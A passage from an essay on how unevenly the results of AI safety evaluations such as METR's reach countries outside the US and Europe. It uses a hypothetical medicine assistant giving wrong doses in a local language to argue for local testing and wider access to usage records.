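Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, a Swedish news report, mentions demands that at least the US Congress see the whole METR study. A member of the Swedish parliament could turn to the EU's AI Office, which can require documents from developers, but a member of parliament in Kenya or Indonesia would have to rely on the published version.

The evaluators' contacts follow the same pattern. The companies whose risk assessments METR has helped to pilot are all American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The public bodies it lists as partners are American, British and European. METR's Chinese index page links to reports in English. Readers can use machine translation, but they still cannot see passages that a developer has removed.

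Evaluators also choose what to investigate, and the most detailed inquiries of 2026 were about loss of control, hacking and the speed of AI research. Those dangers could affect everyone, including people in B. But a METR researcher with full access to the company behind the medicine assistant would probably not have asked how the assistant gave doses in B's language.

People in B could find that out for themselves. Without the developer's permission, anyone could ask a public assistant a thousand questions about fever medicine and check the answers against a dosage table. A health ministry could do it with a few pharmacists, and the results would be better evidence about this danger than an average error rate in a system card. If the developer had published the model's weights, a local university could run the tests on its own computers. But the ministry could show only that the assistant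 gives wrong doses now. It could not establish how many children had received a wrong dose, because the record of what the assistant told the parents belongs to the company and the local firm.
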